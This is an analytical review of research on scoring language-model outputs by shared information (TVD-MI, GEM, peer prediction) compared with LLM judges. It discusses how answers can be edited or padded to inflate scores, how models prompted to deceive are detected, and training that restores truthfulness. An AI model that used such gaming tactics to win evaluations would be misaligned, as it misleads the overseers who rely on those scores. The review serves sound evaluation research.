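The data processing inequality covers only what an agent does to its own signal. In the theory, a fully honest agent reports everything it knows, which for a summary would mean copying out the whole article. A real summary leaves out most of the article. A model that rewrites its summary with access to the article can add what the earlier version omitted, so the new summary can share more information than the old one.

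Suppose the two agents in the example also report each paper's word count, which has 100 equally likely values and is unrelated to the paper's quality. A critic can now ignore the verdicts and check whether the counts match. It is right about every real pair and 99% of shuffled ones, so the score rises from 0.4 to 0.99, although the reviews are no more useful. If only one agent reports the word count, the score stays at 0.4 because the other report contains nothing to match it.

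Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge this problem. Their experiments don't include agents that deliberately add as much detail from the source as possible, and they say that such attacks fall outside the guarantee. They also prompt the critic to look for "shared specific details, facts, or entities", which could make the attacks easier.

The two developers don't have to conspire, because if most models quote an article's first sentence, another developer can notice this and have its model do the same. Lu and colleagues cite a similar result from peer grading, in which all graders rely on a shortcut that takes little effort. No grader can gain by abandoning the shortcut alone, and no other outcome would make some graders better off without making others worse off.

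One remedy is to measure only the information that remains once the shortcut is known. If the critic is given only pairs of papers with the same word count, the count no longer helps it and the score returns to 0.4. Lu and colleagues use this idea in a variant of GPPM, which rewards a review for how much it helps predict another review beyond what the paper's abstract already reveals. But the evaluator has to know what the shortcut is, since controlling for the abstract would not correct for word counts.

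### When the critic makes mistakes

The inequality applies to the information that two reports actually share, but a real critic will miss some of it. An edit may make the missed information easier to spot, so the measured score can rise even though the true amount has stayed the same or fallen.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the Xu and colleagues who studied cycles in preferences) limit how much editing a report can raise its average score in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. If the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true information for the original reports and for every edited version, no edit can raise the average score by more than $2\varepsilon$. They call the condition strong because manipulated text may be unlike anything the critic handles well, and $\varepsilon$ may then be large.

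For TVD-MI, the earlier inequalities give a tighter limit. The average score from a fixed critic can't exceed the true TVD-MI, which editing can't increase. An edit can therefore raise the average score by at most the amount the critic missed in the original reports. If the true TVD-MI is 0.8 and the critic measures 0.6, an agent can gain at most 0.2. That could still be enough to change a ranking, and a weaker critic allows a larger gain. The limit also doesn't protect honest agents from losing points. If an unusual writing style makes a report harder to match, its author will score lower than models that write more conventionally, even if all of them report the same facts.

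Shuffled pairs do give some protection against a critic that responds to appearance. Suppose two models adopt the same headings for every answer, and the critic then accepts 90% of real pairs instead of 80%, but also 40% of shuffled pairs instead of 20%. The score falls from 0.6 to 0.5. But the score can still rise, as it did with the word counts, if a surface pattern varies with the source and matches between models. A tag calculated from the source text, for example, would let the critic recognise real pairs without accepting more shuffled ones.

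Xu and colleagues also suggest giving the critic smaller units of text. One version splits a reference report into single statements, and the critic judges whether the candidate's report supports each one. The score compares this support with the support for statements from an unrelated report. Splitting a report loses some information in theory, but language models often judge single facts more reliably than long passages. This version should also reward completeness more, because a summary containing only the headline would support few of the reference's statements.

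## The main test of information-based scoring against a preference judge

In theory, TVD-MI limits what a model can gain by editing its answer, but that doesn't show that an ordinary language model can use it to tell good answers from bad ones. In 2025, Robertson and Koyejo tested whether one could, using GPT-4o-mini as both the critic and the pairwise judge. Differences in the results should come mainly from the question the model was asked and how they turned its replies into scores. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the revised study in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026.

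### Thirty instructions for the same task

The experiment used ten datasets. Two contain German sentences to translate into English, and seven contain texts to summarise, such as news articles, medical papers and Reddit stories. The tenth contains papers from ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, for the model to review. For each source text, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 answers, each under a different instruction. Robertson and Koyejo treat each instruction as a separate agent and sort the agents into four groups:

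- Faithful agents do the task accurately.
- Style agents keep the content but change the presentation, for example by translating a sentence as a line of poetry.
- Strategic agents distort the content. Some change numbers or places in a news summary, and one misdescribes a paper's method.
- Low-effort agents write too little or stay generic. One summarises a whole article in three bullet points of at most five words each.

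Faithful and style agents count as good faith, and the other two groups count as problematic. A scoring method passes on a dataset if the good-faith agents score higher than the problematic ones by a Cohen's d of more than 0.5.

The labels come from the instructions, so nobody had to grade the roughly 135,000 answers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them except some human-written references. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can detect when one model was given bad instructions, which may be easier or harder than ranking different models.

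The critic's prompt asked, "Do these responses show evidence of coming from the same task/source?" The critic could reply that there was clear evidence, some or none. The judge's prompt was almost the same as Zheng and colleagues' and asked which assistant "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". One version of the judge also saw the source. The other saw only a short task description and the two answers, which is what the critic saw. (An appendix names GPT-4o as critic and judge for the news summaries, but the study's list of settings gives GPT-4o-mini for both.)

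### Changes to the registered plan

Robertson and Koyejo departed from their preregistration in three main ways. They tested ten datasets instead of three, merged the four groups of agents into two, and added an AUC analysis after a discussion with an AI reviewer. The extra datasets make the test stronger, and the AUC analysis is a useful check on the main results.

Merging the groups is more questionable, because some of the style agents aren't obviously good. In peer review, one is excessively positive and another constantly makes unfair comparisons with other work. In translation, an agent that imitates the English of the year 2200 counts as good faith, while one that uses words a child could understand counts as low effort. A judge that prefers the simple translation is wrong by these labels, though many readers would agree with it. The labels suit the critic better, because a strange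 style usually leaves the source recognisable.

### How well each method separated the groups

The table gives Cohen's d for each dataset. A negative value means that the problematic agents scored higher.

| Dataset | Task | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 | News translation | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
| Opus Books | Literary translation | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
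| SAMSum | Summaries of chats | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| PubMed | Medical summaries | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Multi-News | Summaries of several news articles | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| BillSum | Summaries of US bills | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News summaries | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| Reddit TIFU | Summaries of Reddit stories | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| XSum | Very short summaries | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
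| ICLR 2023 | Peer review | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

TVD-MI passed on all ten datasets and the judge with the source on nine. The judge without the source passed on only four. The paper reports six, which is correct only if one ignores the minus signs for Opus Books and ICLR and counts both as passes. Two other information measures, which use word probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B, also passed on all ten. BLEU and ROUGE, which count word overlap with a human reference, passed on six.

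The critic clearly did better than the judge when the judge couldn't see the source. Showing the judge the source removed most of that advantage. The judge's average d was then 3.5, compared with 5.3 for TVD-MI, and it did better than TVD-MI on Opus Books and PubMed. TVD-MI is therefore most useful when an evaluator can't show the judge the source. In his January 2026 talk, Robertson suggested medicine and law as possible applications because of privacy, and concluded only that the method "can complement" preference evaluation.

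The very large values of d appear to compare the average score of a dozen or more agents with the average of a similar number, one source text at a time. Such averaging cancels out much of the variation between single answers, which raises d, so a large d here doesn't mean that TVD-MI almost always recognises a bad answer.

The AUC analysis measures how often a single pair of answers from two faithful agents scores higher than a pair from one faithful and one problematic agent. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on the translation and summary datasets, but only 0.54 in peer review, which is hardly better than guessing. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d of about 1. On the translation and summary datasets, TVD-MI is therefore useful for comparing methods over many texts, but it would misjudge many individual answers.

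Robertson and Koyejo registered a hypothesis that detection would get steadily worse as the answer became shorter relative to the source, but it failed. They found that d rose and then fell, peaking for TVD-MI when the source was about 11 times as long as the answer. The curve is based on only ten datasets, and the fall at high ratios comes almost entirely from peer review. Among the summaries, d does not decline between ratios of 4.8 and 18.5. Differences between tasks could explain the pattern just as well as compression does.

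### When the judge preferred bad answers

The judge without the source preferred the problematic agents on three datasets, although the paper's text mentions only XSum and ICLR. The largest inversion was in peer review. The scores of individual kinds of answer help to explain it:

| Dataset | Answer | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Human reference | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
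| | Faithful | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| | Altered facts | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| | Conspiracy theory | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| | Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |
| ICLR 2023 | Human reference | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| | Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| | Altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| | Misdescribed method | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
| | Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |

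Without seeing the paper, the judge scored a review that misdescribed the method (0.913) as highly as a faithful one (0.909). This failure is understandable, because nothing in a fluent review shows that it describes the wrong method. The judge still scored faithful reviews well above low-effort reviews and reviews with altered results, so the overall inversion must come largely from the style agents, which make up 12 of the 16 good-faith reviewers. If the judge marked down reviews for being pedantic or unreasonably harsh, it may have been right to do so.

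The most striking result came from the news summaries, where one agent added hints of hidden agendas that weren't in the article. The judge gave these summaries 0.777 and the human references 0.117 when it couldn't see the article. When it could, it still gave the summaries 0.703 and the references 0.234, so the missing article can't be the main reason it preferred the summaries.

Length probably contributed, since the human summaries averaged 43 words and the faithful ones 106, and the judge was instructed to consider the level of detail. Robertson and Koyejo treat the human references as the standard of quality, but their writers weren't following the prompt given to GPT-4o-mini. A judge could reasonably prefer a fuller summary to a human one, but preferring a summary with invented conspiracies is much harder to defend.

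TVD-MI didn't detect the conspiracies either, scoring those summaries at 0.623, almost the same as the human references (0.636). The critic matches details, so a summary that adds a false insinuation to the right details still matches. When an agent altered the details, the TVD-MI score fell to 0.371, a much larger drop than in the score from the judge that didn't see the source.

In peer review, TVD-MI scored faithful reviews (0.901) almost the same as low-effort reviews (0.894) and reviews with altered results (0.893), and it scored all three above real reviews by people (0.818). The judge with the source placed the human reviews even lower relative to the others, but it did separate the faithful reviews from the low-effort and altered ones. TVD-MI's failure to separate them fits the theory, since its critic only has to identify the source.

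### Four surface edits on Reddit stories

Robertson and Koyejo then tested whether the methods still worked on the Reddit TIFU summaries after four surface edits that don't change the meaning. Case flipping swaps capital and small letters, format standardisation gives the text a fixed structure, padding adds constant filler, and pattern injection adds artificial context markers.

After the edits, TVD-MI had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76, down from 0.77. The judge with the source had 0.54 to 0.67 and the one without it 0.46 to 0.51. Robertson and Koyejo conclude that the attacks reduced LLM judges to random performance. This describes the judge without the source, but that judge had a d of only 0.05 on these summaries before any edit and so had almost nothing to lose. An AUC of 0.67 is above guessing. (In the paper's first version, the judge with the source reached only 0.51 to 0.54 after the edits,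 so the revised figures make the gap smaller.)

The changes in average score and in Cohen's d give a more mixed picture:

| Edit | TVD-MI: score | TVD-MI: d | Judge with source: score | Judge with source: d | Judge without source: score | Judge without source: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case flipping | +0.070 | −2.26 | −0.111 | −1.09 | −0.110 | −1.00 |
| Standard format | +0.077 | −1.34 | 0.000 | +0.10 | −0.042 | +0.27 |
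| Padding | +0.029 | −0.44 | −0.064 | −0.02 | −0.101 | +0.36 |
| Pattern injection | +0.113 | −1.90 | −0.338 | −2.07 | −0.479 | −0.05 |

On average, the edits lowered TVD-MI's d by 1.48, from 7.23, and lowered the d of the judge with the source by 0.77, from 2.70. TVD-MI's drop was about twice as large, but smaller as a share of its starting value (about 20%, compared with 29%). After the edits, TVD-MI still separated the groups about three times as well as the judge. But TVD-MI had its highest starting d on Reddit TIFU, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would resist such edits in peer review, where it started at 1.82.

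The score changes fit less well with the claim that TVD-MI is harder to game. All four edits raised TVD-MI's scores, although the rise from padding is within the margin of error of 0.05, and none raised the judge's scores. Editing an answer can't increase the true information, so the rises must come from the critic's mistakes. The rises are small, but a developer who used these edits to seek a higher score would have gained something under TVD-MI and nothing under the judge.

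That comparison is a little unfair to TVD-MI, because the edits, such as randomly flipped capitals, weren't designed to appeal to a judge. Markdown, a confident tone and fabricated citations swayed judges in other experiments and would have tested the claim better. The edits were also a mild test of TVD-MI, since none was designed to maximise overlap.

### Llama 3.3 70B as critic and judge

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when Robertson and Koyejo ran the experiment, and a stronger model might judge better. They repeated part of the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B on Opus Books and PubMed. The judge that was given the source beat TVD-MI on both datasets.

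The GPT-4o-mini judge with the source had already beaten TVD-MI on these two datasets, so the result shows that TVD-MI's disadvantage there wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, not that a larger model reverses the order. A stronger judge might also catch up on the other eight datasets, and neither model in the study is nearly as capable as the judges available in late 2026. Judges of 2026 did better than older ones on several tests of surface bias, so the gap found in 2025 may well have shrunk. But a stronger model could also be a better critic, which would help TVD-MI, and nobody seems to have rerun the full ten-dataset comparison with newer models.

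### Getting the same ranking from fewer comparisons

TVD-MI is expensive when there are many agents, because each answer has to be compared with every other agent's answer to the same text. With 30 agents, this takes 870 comparisons per text if the critic sees each pair in both orders. In October 2025, Robertson proposed filling in part of the table of scores by calculation. The method assumes that agent $i$'s score on text $j$ is the agent's ability minus the text's difficulty:

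$$s_{ij} \approx \theta_i - b_j$$

The formula predicts that the gap between two agents' scores is the same on every text. If agent A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3 on one article, and A scores 0.4 on a second, B should score 0.2 on the second. Robertson checked this on the data from the first experiment by taking two agents and two texts at a time. The gap typically changed by 0.08 to 0.15 from one text to the other, but in 5% of cases it changed by about 0.5 or more. The formula is a reasonable approximation for averages but can be badly wrong about a single answer.

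A subset of the scores works well enough for ranking. With 33% of the scores on PubMed, the estimated order of the 30 agents had a rank correlation of 0.972 with the order from the fuller data, and the error in predicting unseen scores rose only from 0.111 to 0.117. The rank correlation was 0.983 on Opus Books and 0.950 on ICLR.

The threefold reduction in evaluations that Robertson describes applies to scores, each of which is an average over comparisons with all the other agents. If an evaluator picks a third of the scores at random and calculates each one in full, they can skip a comparison only when neither agent's score is needed. That is the case for about 45% of comparisons (0.67 × 0.67), so the evaluator would still have to make the other 55%. Skipping more would mean averaging each score over fewer opponents, which would make it noisier.

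Robertson also argues for plain subtraction over the logistic curve used in models such as Bradley–Terry, because the logistic version broke the constant-gap rule three to seven times as badly. Part of that difference comes from a change of units, since the logistic transformation stretches every gap at least twofold. On unseen PubMed scores, the two versions had nearly equal errors of 0.121 and 0.123.

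When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the critic on 100 PubMed texts, the two rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.872. The ranking doesn't depend much on which of these two models is the critic, though both could make the same mistakes. The new method can't improve on the scores it is meant to reproduce. In peer review, the ranking from a third of the scores separated faithful from problematic agents with an AUC of only 0.646, compared with 0.967 on PubMed.

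The follow-up's description of its data doesn't match the first study. It says it reuses the first study's answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, but it lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as the faithful agents. It also says the critic decided whether two answers came from the same agent, whereas the original prompt asked whether they came from the same source. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the follow-up is poor evidence that TVD-MI can rank different companies' models.

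### An outside test with newer models

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues reported the closest thing to an independent replication. They had also put a limit on how much an edit can raise an information-based score. Some of them had developed two competing methods, GEM and GPPM, so they had no obvious reason to favor TVD-MI. On seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, each method scored an answer by comparing it with a reference, which was either a known good answer or another person's answer. The LLM judges also scored one answer at a time, so the study didn't test pairwise preference judging.

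Xu and colleagues made two kinds of changes. Manipulations, such as adding empty filler or making every claim sound stronger, shouldn't raise the score, while degradations, such as deleting every other sentence, should lower it. They counted a failure when a manipulation significantly raised the average score or a degradation didn't significantly lower it.

| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
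|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| TVD-MI on single statements | 0 | 3 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 26 | 10 |

No manipulation raised the TVD-MI score, but at least 18 of the 30 raised each judge's score. This result supports Robertson and Koyejo's claim more directly than their own surface edits do, because these manipulations were meant to raise scores. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not as a critic.

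TVD-MI passed all 30 manipulation tests, but this is less impressive given that it missed 15 of the 37 degradations. A method that gave every answer the same score would also pass all 30 tests, while missing every degradation. TVD-MI scores each answer from two yes-or-no replies, one about the right reference and one about an unrelated reference. Its scores are therefore coarse and noisy, and can miss small changes in either direction.

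Many of the degradations the information-based method missed probably left the source recognisable. On five of the seven datasets, its score didn't fall significantly when a language model compressed the answers to roughly a tenth of their length. On two peer-review datasets, the score didn't fall when the review's verdict was reversed, for example from accept to reject.

The version that splits the reference into single statements largely solves this problem. It missed only three degradations and resisted every manipulation, so its resistance can't be due to insensitivity alone. All three misses involved the same kind of degradation, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the answer from limited context, such as the opening of a news article. The judges often scored these rewrites higher than the originals. But for questions, the limited context was the question itself, and a new answer from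 a capable model may have been better than the original.

TVD-MI also agreed poorly with people. On the four datasets with human ratings, its correlation with them ranged from 0.04 to 0.29, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the statement version and 0.21 to 0.63 for the judges. On every dataset, at least one judge had a higher correlation than the statement version. Choosing the statement version over a judge would therefore mean losing some agreement with human readers but gaining resistance to known manipulations. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of edits and left for future work a test in which an attacker searches for whatever raises the score.

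## Other tests of peer prediction, and what agreement cannot show

TVD-MI needs only a yes-or-no reply from its critic, while other forms of peer prediction use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. Tests of these other methods give some support to the claim that shared information is harder to fake than a good impression. But two models can make the same mistake, and a score based only on what their answers have in common may reward it.

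### Scoring a review by how well it predicts another

Lu and colleagues designed the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) for texts such as reviews of scientific papers. It scores one review, $x$, by how well a language model can predict a peer's review, $y$, after reading $x$:

$$\text{GPPM}(x, y) = \ln P_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid x)$$

One way to calculate the score is to multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word of $y$. If $x$ contains the complaint that the experiments are too small, the model will give a higher probability to the same complaint in $y$.

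Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into an evaluation method called GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It subtracts what the model could have predicted without $x$:

$$\text{GEM}(x, y) = \ln P_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid x) - \ln P_{\text{LLM}}(y)$$

Suppose the model gives the peer's comment a probability of 2% at first and 20% after reading $x$. The GPPM score is ln 0.2, or −1.61, and the GEM score is ln 10, or 2.30. Subtracting the log of the initial probability doesn't change which of two reviews predicts the same peer better, but it stops papers with easily predicted reviews from producing higher scores. The average GEM score over many papers estimates Shannon information.

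Both methods first have a language model rewrite the reviews in a uniform style, so that similar phrasing counts for less. Like GPPM, GEM has a variant, GEM-S, that discounts what the paper's abstract already reveals.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the peer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ by being lazy or dishonest. The proof assumes that the language model's probabilities are close to the true ones for every possible review, which they call a strong assumption. In their tests on ICLR reviews, the average score fell when a GPT-4 review replaced a human one, and fell further with GPT-3.5. They interpret the three kinds of review as three levels of effort. But the peer reviews were written by people, so the human reviews may have had an advantage simply because people tend to raise similar points.

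### Rephrased and padded reviews

Xu and colleagues tested GEM on 300 papers from ICLR 2023, using one human review of each paper as the candidate and two others as references. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the probabilities. For comparison, GPT-4o scored each review separately, so the test doesn't cover pairwise judging. The table shows how much each of six edits to the reviews changed the average score, measured as Cohen's d. The first three edits should lower the score, and the last three shouldn't raise it.

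| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o fills in the deleted sentences | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| New review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o rephrases the review | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases the review | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

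All three cosmetic changes raised the judge's scores slightly, by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, and none raised GEM's. More seriously, the judge scored reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone well above real ones. However, it was about three times as sensitive as GEM to the removal of half the sentences.

It isn't clear how much of GEM's resistance to manipulation comes from measuring information. GPT-4o rewrites and summarises every review before GEM scores it, which probably removes most of the filler. A judge given the same cleaned-up reviews might have resisted too. Results from GEM-raw, a version without this step, should show how much the rewriting contributes, but the published figures for the three cosmetic changes are identical to those for the first three changes, which looks like a copying error. Some manipulations raised GEM's score in the broader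 replication of August 2026.

Across about 180 student evaluations of project proposals, the GPT-4o judge's scores correlated more strongly with an instructor's grades (0.54) than did scores from GEM-S (0.48) or GEM (0.43).

Xu and colleagues also used GEM to rank models as reviewers, and several large models outscored the average human. The humans came first once the method also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' own authors had stated. The ranking depends on which shared information the evaluator discounts. GEM needs references that contain original human information. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the references came from GPT-4o, it might unfairly get the highest score.

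### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same kind of score to evaluate and train models. Several participant models answer a question and take turns as source and target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns the improvement, added up over all targets $t$ and experts $j$:

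$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \left[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\right]$$

The expert doesn't have to know the right answer or choose a winner, so Qiu and colleagues argue that it can be much weaker than the participants.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. If everyone else is honest, no participant can then expect to gain by lying, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that they come from the same population and that there are enough participants and experts. The number of each must be at least

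$$\frac{16c}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $c$ is a bound on how strongly answers are related and how far beliefs differ, $\varepsilon$ is the most that anyone can gain by lying, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers.

With $c = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and four possible answers, the formula requires 720 participants and 720 experts. For free text of 1,000 characters, it requires nearly 780,000 of each. Many of the experiments used four participants and one expert. The method may work with such small groups, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

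### Why a weaker expert might work better

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, with answers typically 300–1,000 words long. With Mistral 7B as the expert, Llama 3.1 405B usually scored higher than the 70B version, which usually scored higher than the 8B version. An expert can thus help rank models almost 60 times its size.

To test resistance to deception, researchers prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and measured how well the scores identified the honest ones. Peer prediction did this better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. An LLM judge did worse as the participants became larger relative to it, and was worse than guessing when they were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

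The gap between the scores of honest and deceptive answers is wider with a weak expert because it relies on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. A strong expert can predict the target's answer unaided and learns little from the source.

That is plausible, but the results for individual models are less tidy. This table shows how often the honest copy outscored the deceptive one:

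| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-0.5B participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 71.3% |

The smallest experts did best with the larger participants, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-7B did equally well with participants one-fourteenth its size, and Qwen2.5-3B did no better than guessing with either group. The choice of expert model seems to matter at least as much as its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, so in practice the method may still need some labels.

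Identifying honest models is also different from identifying correct answers. In one test, the correlation between the peer prediction score and whether an answer was right was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter LLM judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this can't be the main reason, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80.

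The method did better when average scores were compared with average accuracy across domains. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Restoring truthfulness with a tiny expert

Qiu and colleagues also used the score as a training signal. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than choosing the answers with an LLM judge, even when the judge was Mistral 7B.

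The answers came from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, only one of which was told to deceive. Most of the training material was therefore honest, and the expert had to recognise a dishonest minority. The judges had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair. But the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction can recover the truth when most participants are wrong.

In a separate test with four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

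### Models that make the same mistakes

Models that make the same mistakes can outscore a correct model even when none of them is deceptive. Suppose models A, B and C answer 100 questions with four options each. C is always right. A and B are right on the first 60 questions and choose the same wrong option on each of the other 40. If all four options are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so the TVD-MI is 0.75 between A and B but only 0.35 between C and each of them. If each model's score is the sum of its two TVD-MI values, A and B score 1.10 each and C ranks last with 0.70.

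Comparison with shuffled pairs doesn't prevent this, because A and B make the same mistake as each other on each question, and that mistake changes from question to question. The critic therefore treats their matching mistakes as shared information.

Real models do make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong:

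| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of the excess could arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The cause hardly matters to an evaluator who relies on agreement. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. The mistakes that better models still make may therefore be more alike.

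Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

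$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide less information than five independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis did not account for errors the judges shared.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer.

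Near-unanimous agreement among models can also show that the official answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but they show that agreement can sometimes be strong evidence.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

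A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. The questions were difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond and competition maths problems from AIME. More consistent answers were more often correct, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

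The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA results. Those highly consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its GPQA answers, so high consistency was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

Part of this consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% on a sample of 48 questions, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, whichever answer appeared there. This bias can't affect free-form answers, which have no lettered options.

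Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with an expected 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases (50%), which could be chance. The samples are small, and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, but the pattern matches the results of Kim and colleagues' much larger study.

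Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, reports that 60% of wrong answers to financial questions were highly consistent. How far to trust a consistent answer also depends on how many correct answers are consistent. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, 855 of them consistently, and 60 of its 100 wrong answers are also consistent. A consistent answer is then right 93% of the time, so agreement is still useful, but it can't distinguish the 60 wrong answers from the 855 right ones.

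### Overlap and majority opinion

Proponents reply that peer prediction differs from a majority vote. Qiu and colleagues point out that a vote only works with answers that can be counted, which excludes long explanations, and that it always ties when two participants disagree. Their method often identified which of two participants was honest. The advantage of weak experts also remained when the participants came from different model families and when half were honest and half deceptive.

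They also argue that a well-informed participant can anticipate other people's mistakes, while a poorly informed one can't anticipate the right answer. If so, a correct minority could outscore a mistaken majority.

This argument doesn't work with an ideal expert, because shared information is symmetrical:

$$\ln\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \ln\frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)P(y)} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

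The right and wrong answers help to predict each other to exactly the same degree, so two participants would tie. The difference Qiu and colleagues observed must come from the expert's imperfect estimates. The published algorithm also appears to pair each answer with itself, which could separate two participants by rewarding unusual answers. Weak language models may well make errors that favour honest answers, as the experiments suggest, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

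The more modest reply is that these scores should complement other evidence, as Robertson claims for TVD-MI. Xu and colleagues describe GEM as a measure of how informative a review is. An evaluator could use such a score to detect vague or padded answers, and use fact-checking or expert judgment to assess correctness.

### When a ranking is recoverable without labels

Imperfect judges can still produce a correct ranking. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when judges' scores alone determine the true order of models. Their result is for pointwise scoring and depends on how many levels the scale has.

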